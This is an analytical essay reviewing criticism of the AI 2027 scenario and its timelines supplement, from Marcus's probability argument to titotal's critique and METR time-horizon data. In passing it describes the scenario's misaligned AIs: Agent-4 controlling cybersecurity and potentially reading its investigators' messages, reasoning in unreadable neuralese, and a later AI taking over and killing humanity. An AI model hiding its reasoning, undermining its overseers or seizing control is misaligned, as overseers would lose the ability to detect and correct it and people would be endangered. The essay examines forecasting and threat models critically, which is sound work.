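Marcus made the charge most fully in an essay published in May 2025, the source of The Week's quotations. He had read a little of AI 2027 in draft, thought its authors worth listening to, and mostly supported their aim of getting people to act on the risks of AI. But he compared the result to the novels of Michael Crichton, who liked to put graphs and citations into thrillers, and he thought it relied on storytelling where it needed evidence. He argued that the plot strings together unlikely events, that nothing in it explains how each AI gets built, that literary devices cover the gaps, and that the authors didn't weigh any alternatives. These objections are independent of one another and vary a good deal in quality.

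### Eight steps at 5% each

Marcus called the scenario "a house of improbable longshots". The earliest longshot is that by the end of 2025 OpenBrain has an AI that is great at helping with AI research, about six months after agents still bungle simple errands. He doubted it and pointed to the industry's record of broken promises, such as the 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. By his count, such cars were running in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities in 2025.

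To show how such doubts accumulate, he supposed that the plot needs eight critical conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous, perhaps ridiculously so. He treated the conditions as independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of the others. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

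The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he doesn't derive from anything.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

He doesn't list the eight conditions either. He mentions some candidates, such as agents becoming reliable, someone inventing neuralese, and humans losing without a fight, but nobody can check the probability of a step he hasn't named. Still, the bottom row should trouble anyone who takes the whole plot literally, because it shows that even a person who is 90% sure of every step should expect the story to fail.

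Marcus assumed "for simplicity" that the steps were independent, which contradicts his argument a few lines earlier that every later event depends on capable research agents arriving on time. The correct method is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. An AI that was already good at research in 2026 would make the breakthroughs of 2027 easier, which is the idea behind an intelligence explosion.

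Dependence between the steps can make their combined chance much higher than Marcus calculated. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 5% chance that current methods can automate AI research. If they can, each of the eight steps has a 90% chance, and if they can't, each has a 0.5% chance. Each step then has an overall chance of about 5%, as Marcus supposed, but the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.9^8, or about 2%, which is more than 500 million times his figure. Dependence can also lower the total. A committee has more reason to switch off a more alarming AI, so the 6–4 vote to carry on may be less likely after a whistleblower's leak than without one.

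Marcus mostly doubts that each advance will come by the stated time, but his multiplication also treats a late advance as one that never comes. He then draws a conclusion about the whole next decade, which is much longer than the scenario allows, though elsewhere in the essay he says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years. His point about delay works better without the multiplication. If eight steps have to happen in sequence and each takes six months longer than planned, superintelligence arrives four years late, at the end of 2031. That is a serious objection to the scenario's date, and the later date is close to some of the authors' own median estimates.

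Marcus calculated his tiny probability for the scenario unfolding "as advertised". In the race ending, that includes bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, that sit in offices approving of whatever the AI does. He also includes a "bloodless coup", which happens in the slowdown ending and brings elections to China. An AI could take over without any of this, and without China stealing Agent-2 or the committee splitting 6–4. If 200 different stories ended in takeover and each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of takeover would be 20%.

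On the website of the political writer Richard Hanania, a reader objected to a similar calculation by reversing its logic, arguing that AI could kill everyone in several ways and humanity has to escape all of them. With Marcus's own inputs, eight independent dangers at 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. Another reader replied that history supports the optimists, since no technology has ever killed everyone, and was told that this was survivorship bias. Neither calculation is evidence about AI, because each result follows from its author's assumptions.

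In a blog post a few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that events would probably not follow the scenario, because at least one shock, such as a market crash or a war over Taiwan, was more likely than not. They disagreed with Marcus about how unlikely the individual steps were.

### How each agent is built

Marcus argues that AI 2027 gives no causal mechanism by which such dangerous machines could appear within three years. He writes that Agent-2 "basically just happens, by magic", and he dismisses the two breakthroughs behind Agent-3, neuralese ("whatever that is") and iterated distillation and amplification, as science-fiction jargon.

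Kokotajlo and colleagues explain what they mean by neuralese. A language model reasons by writing out tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries log2(100,000), or 16.6, bits of information. Inside the model, thousands of numbers pass from one layer to the next, but almost all of that detail is lost when the model picks a single token. With neuralese, developers would feed those numbers back into the early layers, so that the model could continue a line of thought without putting it into words. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a token.

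AI 2027 cites a 2024 Meta paper that tried neuralese, which lets a model reason without writing its thoughts as text, and explains why, as far as its team knew, no leading company was using it. A model that thinks in tokens can train on a whole sentence at once because every word is known in advance. A model that uses neuralese has to train one token at a time, which wastes computing power. AI 2027 forecasts that this trade-off would look better by April 2027 and names substitutes in case it didn't, such as artificial languages that people can't read. It also accepts that the first AIs to automate research might still think in mostly honest English. In that case, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

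Iterated distillation and amplification is a training loop with two steps. In the amplification step, developers use far more computing power than usual on each problem, for instance by letting a model think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. In the distillation step, they train a new model to reach the same answers quickly. They then repeat the process with the new model. AI 2027 gives AlphaGo as an example, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go.

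The loop only works if something can tell a good answer from a bad one. That is possible in Go, where each game has a winner, and in programming, where a computer can test the code. Marcus objects that nobody knows how to check synthetic training data about, say, a drone war between India and Pakistan or the effects of a 30% tariff, and he says AI 2027 never addresses this. Kokotajlo and colleagues do acknowledge the problem, but they assume it gets solved, writing that by 2027 the models have become good enough at verifying "more subjective things".

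Marcus's examples aren't quite the right ones, because in early 2027 OpenBrain needs an AI that can do AI research, not one that can predict the effect of tariffs. AI experiments do give measurable results, though they are slow and expensive. But the difficulty returns when OpenBrain tries to teach research taste, which AI 2027 admits is hard to train because feedback takes so long. In the scenario, a thousand copies of Agent-3 work on research challenges and are scored on how impressive their results are, but AI 2027 doesn't explain who could judge that reliably. This is the biggest gap in the technical story, and it falls in the same months of 2027 that Roose had doubts about.

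Marcus is also right about Agent-4, which makes "substantial algorithmic strides" that AI 2027 never describes. He is wrong about Agent-5, for which the scenario does give a mechanism, though a speculative one. In the race ending, Agent-4 studies tiny neural networks until it understands them, works out which of its methods still succeed on large ones, and then rewrites much of its own network as readable code. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this could bring large gains because ordinary training improves a network through small adjustments and can get stuck, while a designer who understood the network could make big changes.

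A forecaster doesn't always need to explain how each advance will be made. Somebody who predicted in 1975 that computer chips would keep getting denser could rely on the trend for as long as it lasted, without designing the later chips. Marcus thinks AI 2027 also misreads its trend, but that is an argument about its calculations. The authors can also reply that nobody can list in advance what the later agents would invent, since those agents would be better researchers than any human. That is fair, but it applies only once such a researcher exists, so it can't support the steps that lead up to Agent-4.

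### Thriller techniques

Ewan Morrison, a novelist, helped Marcus identify the literary devices. They noticed that AI 2027 begins in neutral language and later describes the AIs in emotional, human terms, and that it goes inside the President's worried mind. They also noticed that it tends to move to politics when a reader might ask how the machine works. Marcus's example is that readers hear about Agent-3 from a White House briefing. It's a poor example, because the March 2027 entry, which comes before the briefing, describes how OpenBrain built Agent-3.

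The document's layout supports Marcus better. The technical explanations are in boxes that readers have to open on the website, and in appendices in the PDF. The main text mentions "neuralese recurrence and memory" in brackets without explaining it. Anyone who leaves the boxes closed gets roughly the experience Marcus describes. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, made the same complaint in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, writing that the authors "obscure the actual research" with very specific narrative.

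Alexander partly agreed. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he wrote that many people seemed to have missed the research supplements, which he said turn the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". He was defending the project, but his wording implies that the scenario is only a cool story without the supplements, and most of the public encountered it without them.

Marcus also objects to the "drives" that Agent-1 picks up in training, because he thinks no existing language model has a personality or drives in any deep sense. Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated this objection in two footnotes. In one they invite sceptical readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", and in the other they call the passage speculation on a controversial and confusing subject. The objection only slightly weakens the scenario, because the plot depends only on how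 Agent-1 behaves.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has often written with Marcus, criticized the scenario's claim that Agent-1 has "PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. In the scenario, this knowledge helps to explain why Agent-1 could assist terrorists with a bioweapon. Davis often felt that people who make such predictions had no idea what expert knowledge involves outside computing, and he noted that AIs still made mistakes that someone who knew nothing about a subject would avoid. The phrase would be acceptable in a novel, but a forecaster should explain how to tell whether it has come true.

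Other readers questioned the plot. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why Agent-4 lets itself get caught, since it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and should be able to read the researchers' messages about it and fight back before the committee cuts off its shared memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. In the exchange, which Kokotajlo and colleagues reprint, he said he had thought of it before but decided not to change the story because there were several ways it could make sense. For example, Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or the committee might manage to decide out of its sight. He added that readers who still weren't satisfied could take the problem as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. His answer is candid, but the scenario's hopeful ending still depends on Agent-4 failing to notice that it is being investigated, despite its superhuman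 hacking ability.

### Which alternatives did the authors weigh?

Marcus wrote that there was "no serious analysis of alternative scenarios at all", though he concedes in a footnote that AI 2027 has two endings and that he was discussing only the darker one. The authors also explored many other branches while writing, linked to a branch written by David Abecassis, who had given early feedback, and offered money for more. AI Futures Project reports that most of its war games reached superintelligence but that they ended in many different ways. Sometimes the AI did what people intended, and sometimes governments let the leading company take control. In some games somebody invaded Taiwan, and a few ended in a third world war.

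However, all of these games began in the scenario's April 2027, with a superhuman coder already built and China already in possession of its weights. The players varied the politics but not the technology. The two published endings do the same, so readers never see the outcome most sceptics expected, in which an AI that writes superb code is hopeless at choosing experiments.

The games are also weaker evidence than the word "wargames" in the introduction to AI 2027 may suggest. In an earlier version of the game that AI Futures Project described before publication, each player states what his side does and what effect he thinks it would have. If others disagree, they discuss it briefly and the facilitators rule. Such a game can show the authors options they had missed. But its outcome depends on the beliefs of the people in the room, and those who set the starting point and make the rulings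 already expect AI to move fast.

Marcus was more justified in saying that the scenario doesn't give the likelihood of other outcomes. AI 2027 doesn't put a probability on either ending. The authors did publish a range of dates for the superhuman coder, but in a supplement that few of the story's readers opened. Marcus called the supplement thoughtful, but by his reading only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2027, and all of them allowed for much later dates, even after 2050.

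### Inference Magazine's two readings

Inference Magazine offered a more sympathetic version of the charge. Its reviewer recommended reading AI 2027 both as a forecast and as speculative fiction, and thought that reading it as fiction revealed the almost religious expectations of people who work on AGI. One of the authors had called the scenario a conservative position in which trends continue and nobody does anything insane, but the reviewer thought it looked more like a "backwards rationalisation" for how a singularity could happen.

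Kokotajlo and colleagues deny working backwards and say they wrote successive drafts with no particular ending in mind. That doesn't settle the matter, because people who discard drafts until the result seems plausible tend to finish with a story that fits what they already believed, even if they write every draft from front to back. The date is a clearer case, because they kept the story set in 2027 after Kokotajlo's own median forecast had moved.

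The reviewer expected very good coding agents very soon, but thought a superhuman coder might arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, and doubted that it would speed up research as much as it does in AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027. Inference Magazine estimated that the copies use the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip, which leaves 5 million for experiments, or 25 for each copy. The reviewer thought this a poor use of chips, because AI research is limited by the number of experiments a lab can run. An idea that helps a small model can harm a large one, so labs may test it at ten or twelve sizes before they trust it, and each test can take days or weeks. The reviewer would have preferred 33,000 copies and 6 million chips for experiments. In the scenario's supplement, superhuman coders make research five times faster, while the reviewer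 guessed between 1.2 and three times.

The software developer Steve Newman raised a related objection. He noted that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to do in about a year research that would take people a century. If even 1% of that work had to go at its old pace, it would fill the year by itself. In reply, they endorsed a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that once AIs are better than the best humans at every part of research, no task remains that only people can do. Greenblatt agreed that computing power could still be a bottleneck, but thought that AIs with better judgement would get more out of it. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as the typical one. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would then get 100 times as much as the best employee.

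Greenblatt acknowledged that this looks aggressive, and it extends a guess about human employees far beyond the human range. It also applies mainly to the later agents. He conceded that hard-to-automate tasks would matter at the superhuman coder stage, which the reviewer had focused on, but doubted they would change the overall result much. If the reviewer's guess about that stage is right, Agent-3 would take considerably longer to produce Agent-4, and the scenario would fall behind schedule well before the committee's vote in October 2027.

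Inference Magazine also questioned the scenario's finances. In the scenario, the leading labs use 80% to 87% of their computing power in 2027 for research and only the rest to serve paying customers. To afford this, OpenBrain needs about $120 billion in revenue by the second quarter of that year, while OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. When another critic, Anton Leicht, made a similar point, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so that the intelligence explosion takes. They noted that investors had valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, at $30 billion. Investors might well keep paying for a year. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought progress through 2027 could plausibly be five times slower than they depict, and investors might not be willing to wait five years.

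Inference Magazine's reviewer found the politicians least believable. The Oversight Committee is "jubilant" when Agent-5 offers a decisive victory over China, but the reviewer thought real governments would be terrified of upsetting the nuclear balance. The story frightened the reviewer less because its disasters depended on leaders behaving irresponsibly. The review's own historical example makes this less reassuring. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war, or even start one, before the Soviets could build an atomic bomb. No president took his advice, but his support for the idea shows that intelligent people can favour such risks.

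### Factories, robots and extinction

Another objection is that scenarios of human extinction neglect physical logistics. An AI can think as fast as its chips allow, but it still depends on people to mine ore, generate electricity and replace worn-out parts. It would need machines that could take over this work before it killed those people.

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, but the killing doesn't start until mid-2030. *Introducing AI 2027* gives the reason, which is that the AI moves against humans only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. It gets its factories with human permission, in special zones that both governments set up willingly. The scenario covers these logistics, so an objection to them has to be about whether the numbers are realistic.

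Some of the scenario's numbers are hard to defend. AI 2027 notes that America builds about a million cars a month and suggests that converting 10% of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. This works only if a factory can build one robot for every car it used to make. Marcus complained in a footnote that the numbers were made up and that the scenario trivialised the work of converting a factory. He was right about the calculation, but it is a rough aside, and a smaller figure would only delay the scenario's ending.

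According to an analysis in Scientific American, an AI would need three things to cause human extinction: the aim of wiping people out, control of the physical systems that could do it, and the ability to persuade people. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial chemicals, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, would be enough to make the planet too hot for humans to live on. The analysts judged every method they studied immensely challenging and thought that none could happen by accident. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 meets all three requirements. It finds that humans are in its way, governments have already handed over the factories and weapons, and years of good advice have made people trust it. The scenario covers the killing in a few sentences, and specialists would have to judge whether biological weapons and drones could then kill everyone.

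### Does the word "forecast" fit?

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI 2027 in ways that can look contradictory. They call it "A research-backed AI scenario forecast" in the text their site supplies to search engines, and their stated goal is predictive accuracy, but they admit in the PDF that "much of this is guesswork". Before publication, AI Futures Project told visitors that any forecast as specific as this one "will inevitably be inaccurate", and that it was trying to write the most accurate story it could at that level of detail.

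These statements are consistent, since the most likely story can still be unlikely. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely exact sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, as heads is the better guess on every toss. But that sequence has only a 0.6% chance (0.6^10), and it isn't typical, because on average four of the ten tosses come up tails. Similarly, a forecaster who honestly picks the most likely event at each step can end up with a story that is very improbable and runs more smoothly than real life.

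Calling the scenario a forecast isn't dishonest, but it invites misunderstanding, because newspaper readers expect a forecast to describe something that will probably happen. The authors did state their uncertainty, in footnotes, collapsed boxes and Alexander's launch post. They estimated that the progress that takes the AIs about a year in the story could plausibly take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, a range that should have appeared beside the title.

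Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who found the story too smooth, called it "a really impressive scenario/forecast", and using both words may be the best way to describe it. How well "forecast" fits depends on the part of the document. The early entries contain forecasts in the ordinary sense, with numbers anyone can check. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that agents will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, by mid-2025, and that Agent-1 will score 80% early in 2026. A typical skilled person scores about 70%. AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The story continues for years after that, and by its end Marcus's label of fiction is fair, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned carefully about what to include.

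Huang argued in Reboot that trying to predict AI accurately is counterproductive, because forecasters with impressive credentials make one future look inevitable when people could still choose another. The authors had said in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, that they weren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events wouldn't happen. Huang thought a footnote was the wrong place to say this. Wanting a forecast to be accurate is also in tension with wanting readers to prevent what it describes. The authors could have avoided this by presenting the race ending as what happens if nobody changes course, but they called the whole scenario their best guess.

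Alexander defended the form by saying that he and his co-authors wanted to write something concrete enough for people to say "that's totally wrong" and produce their own version. Lunt did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, where he quoted that remark, called the scenario way off, and published rival predictions, having realised that he couldn't gloat at Christmas 2027 unless he had committed himself beforehand. A commenter there objected that even if AI 2027 had the direction right, its concrete details were likely to be wrong, so a critic who beat it on the details wouldn't have shown much. That is reasonable, but it also makes the authors' accuracy hard to judge. If neither wrong details nor late dates count against them, they needed to say in advance what would, and outside the benchmark scores and a couple of small bets they mostly didn't.

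## Did the calculations behind the story support the date?

In *Timelines Forecast*, a research supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch to put probabilities on when a superhuman coder would arrive. They gave 2027 a substantial chance, but most of their median dates were later.

The story took its date from Kokotajlo's median at the start of the project, not from these calculations. In *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Eli Lifland told Filan (2026) that the team's estimates of computing power came early and were used directly in the story, whereas the timelines forecast came late and mainly explained the team's reasoning. The supplement can therefore show whether 2027 was a reasonable choice, but not how the team arrived at it.

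### From 15 minutes to ten years

Lifland and Jurkovic say a company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents have to write the code for experiments but don't have to decide which experiments are worth running, so a superhuman coder could exist without the research taste that the story's later months depend on.

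One of the two methods behind the AI 2027 date extends a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had published shortly before. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In early 2025, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, achieved by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

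METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months from 2024 on, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* acknowledged the complaint that the group relied too heavily on extending lines on graphs, but argued that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

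The forecasters also had to decide how long the horizon must become. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six-month tasks would be enough in a real company. He raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and because many of the people METR timed were new to the code. On problems in METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. These are sensible reasons to require a longer horizon, but they don't show how much longer, and the width of Lifland's range suggests he was very unsure.

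### A curve that reaches infinity

The date also depends on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that it would take 10% less time, and a 10% chance that it would take longer. Jurkovic gave these outcomes chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. These figures exclude any speedup from using AI in AI research, which the model added separately.

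If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

If the count starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. A superhuman coder needs only a finite horizon, which the curve reaches earlier. The next table uses the forecasters' median values and their 2,000-hour working year, with no other adjustments.

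| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months, early 2029 | 29 months, autumn 2027 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, spring 2031 | 37 months, spring 2028 |

None of these dates is as early as March 2027, when the story's superhuman coder appears. The forecasters then added four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they sell, for a net delay of about three months. They also made a large reduction by assuming that AI would speed up research well before it could replace the programmers. With that included, Lifland's median for this method was August 2027.

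### Benchmarks and the gaps after them

Lifland put significantly more weight on a different method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built and scores automatically. He and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude managed about 0.6 when it could keep the best of many attempts. They decided the benchmark would stop being useful at a score of 1.5, roughly what they expected of the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

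An AI with that score would still be a long way from doing an engineer's job. The forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace would close each gap.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
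| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Most of these numbers are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, and the forecasters said they had much better data for the time horizon and cost than for the others. The largest disagreement is over feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked it about three times. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that by this stage AI would probably handle feedback about as well as people do. They expected the difficulty to be planning when feedback is hard to get, and serving dozens of people with unclear, changing goals.

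*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, since people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply accepts that people once expected a machine that could master chess to be generally intelligent. But it argues that with most earlier benchmarks, it was clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. The row for "anything else" is meant to allow for undiscovered gaps, and the forecasters' figures for it run from three months to more than a year.

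Each forecaster then made an overall estimate that took in events outside the models. Lifland and Jurkovic published these medians, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Time horizons, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
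| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |
| Overall, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three overall medians fall after 2027. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year to their model's result because governments might intervene and AI companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their top priority. Marcus's count of one forecast in three with even odds by 2027 is correct for the benchmarks-and-gaps method but too generous for the overall estimates.

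The authors had already disclosed this by mid-2025, in the first footnote on AI 2027's front page. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the footnote, which said that the team's median was somewhat later than the story and that the story showed something like their mode. The November 2025 note only made the point more prominent.

### The physicist's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long attack on the supplement, calling its models "bad" in the title. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised it as highly detailed and noted that titotal had let the original authors comment first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) answered it point by point in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They rejected most of it but paid titotal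 and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

titotal argued that the supplement gave hardly any reason for the accelerating curve. One of its reasons even pointed the wrong way. A footnote had suggested that the trend would look more like acceleration once one allowed for companies releasing models sooner after training them. But suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart, releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The releases are only 18 months apart, so progress looks a third faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument and agreed that the rest of their reasoning had been "underdeveloped".

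They didn't withdraw the curve, and now thought they should have given acceleration more than a 45% chance. Their main argument was that an AI better than human experts at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, because no task would be too long for it. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some point for such an AI to arrive. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

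This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun at 15 minutes, or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland's own estimates suggest a later start. He thinks the skills needed for long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, become the most important ones when tasks last weeks or months. When he compared the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he got a reduction of about 7% per doubling between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The May 2025 revision had already moved in this direction, with only a 25% chance that the acceleration was under way from the beginning.

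### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

titotal also pointed out that the 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon. If the best AI in April 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the curve would still reach infinity in January 2029. It would take 44 months to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, and would cover everything from 15 minutes to eternity in the last month. This looks absurd, and titotal took it as a sign that the curve was wrong.

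Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If doublings take 4.5 months at 15 minutes and were longer before that by the same rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years, and the whole climb to 15 minutes takes about 160. This removes the absurd result, but the end date still depends heavily on the estimate of the current doubling time, since only that estimate and the 10% reduction per doubling determine it. If the first doubling takes seven months, METR's long-run average, the horizon reaches infinity in 70 months instead of 45.

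### What the model implied about the past

One easy way to test a model of steady trends is to run it backwards. When titotal did this, the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. The model also implied that a few years earlier, AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

Lifland traced both failures largely to a bug. The model raises the progress multiplier from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant to interpolate the benefit from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, so that the multiplier halfway along would be √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. The code instead interpolated the multiplier and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. As a result, the model had AI speeding up research too much too early. Fixing this bug alone made the median nine months later.

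With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits the past fairly well, and better than the constant one does. A rough calculation shows why. METR estimated two seconds for GPT-3, a 2020 model, which is almost nine doublings below 15 minutes. If we count back from April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months puts that level at the end of 2021, while doubling times that were longer in the past put it in mid-2019. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the good fit was mostly luck, because they hadn't checked it before publishing.

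Even a good fit would be weak evidence. METR had only about a dozen data points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. They also accepted that the RE-Bench step in their preferred method served little purpose. They had set the date for that step by judgement, so the S-shaped curve only informed their guesses. titotal had first accused them of leaving those guesses out of the supplement, but retracted the charge when they pointed to the table that listed them.

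### The graph the public saw

Few readers opened the supplement, but many saw a graph on AI 2027's website and on social media. In it, a line curves steeply up through METR's measurements towards March 2027. titotal called it a "false graph" because the model hadn't produced the line. The graph's caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 until the authors corrected it in July.

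Lifland and Kokotajlo said the line was a simplified illustration of the story, and that Lifland had meant to replace it with a real result but ran out of time. While preparing their reply, they found that the line also didn't match its caption, because of another bug. They apologised, but thought titotal exaggerated the importance of the mistake.

The difference between the public line and the model's typical result mattered most when new models came out. Kokotajlo posted that new data seemed consistent with the prediction, though he added that it was "way too early to call", and Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest models had landed on the faster curve. The authors later argued that they had understated their case, because the public line was higher in 2025 than the model's typical result and so set new models a harder target. They are right that the target was harder. But the forecast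 had never included that line, so people who saw the points land near it were mistaken in thinking this tested the forecast.

### What the supplement could support

The May 2025 revision, prompted by Johnson's comments, had already moved Lifland's median under the horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change added 13 months by properly allowing for diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement in AI software takes more research than the last. Together with the later bug fix, the revisions put the median at November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

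Lifland and Kokotajlo consider corrections of this size normal in a young field. They defended publishing a rough model because, they said, the alternative is intuition alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. In his view, a person who refuses to guess when AGI will arrive and enrols anyway has in effect assumed that it is far off. titotal preferred plans that would work in almost any future, and declined to offer a rival model because it would also be shaky. Lifland and Kokotajlo also favoured such plans, but thought the plans should allow for AGI coming soon.

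A 30% chance is enough for that purpose, so the errors don't refute the claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. But the number rests on judgement as much as on data, as the authors acknowledged in a disclaimer they added in December 2025. A reader who works on AI safety commented under their reply that the model assumes current methods are enough. The reader thought superintelligence would more likely than not need at least one new breakthrough, which could take any length of time.

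The supplement gives much less support to the story's schedule. It forecasts one milestone, assuming that no war, disaster or deliberate slowdown gets in the way. The schedule requires that milestone by March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later. If, for illustration, the first had a 20% chance and the second had a 30% chance of following that quickly, the chance of both would be 6%. Including the story's other events, such as the theft of a model and a vote, would lower the probability further.

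### METR's measurements in 2026

Later measurements have been favorable to the supplement's doubling time. In December 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthened their estimate to between 5.5 and six months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or just under three months, for tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon at that success rate was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the measure the supplement used.

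By May 2026, METR's time horizon estimates had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the longest task used to measure the original trend had taken people about 30 hours.

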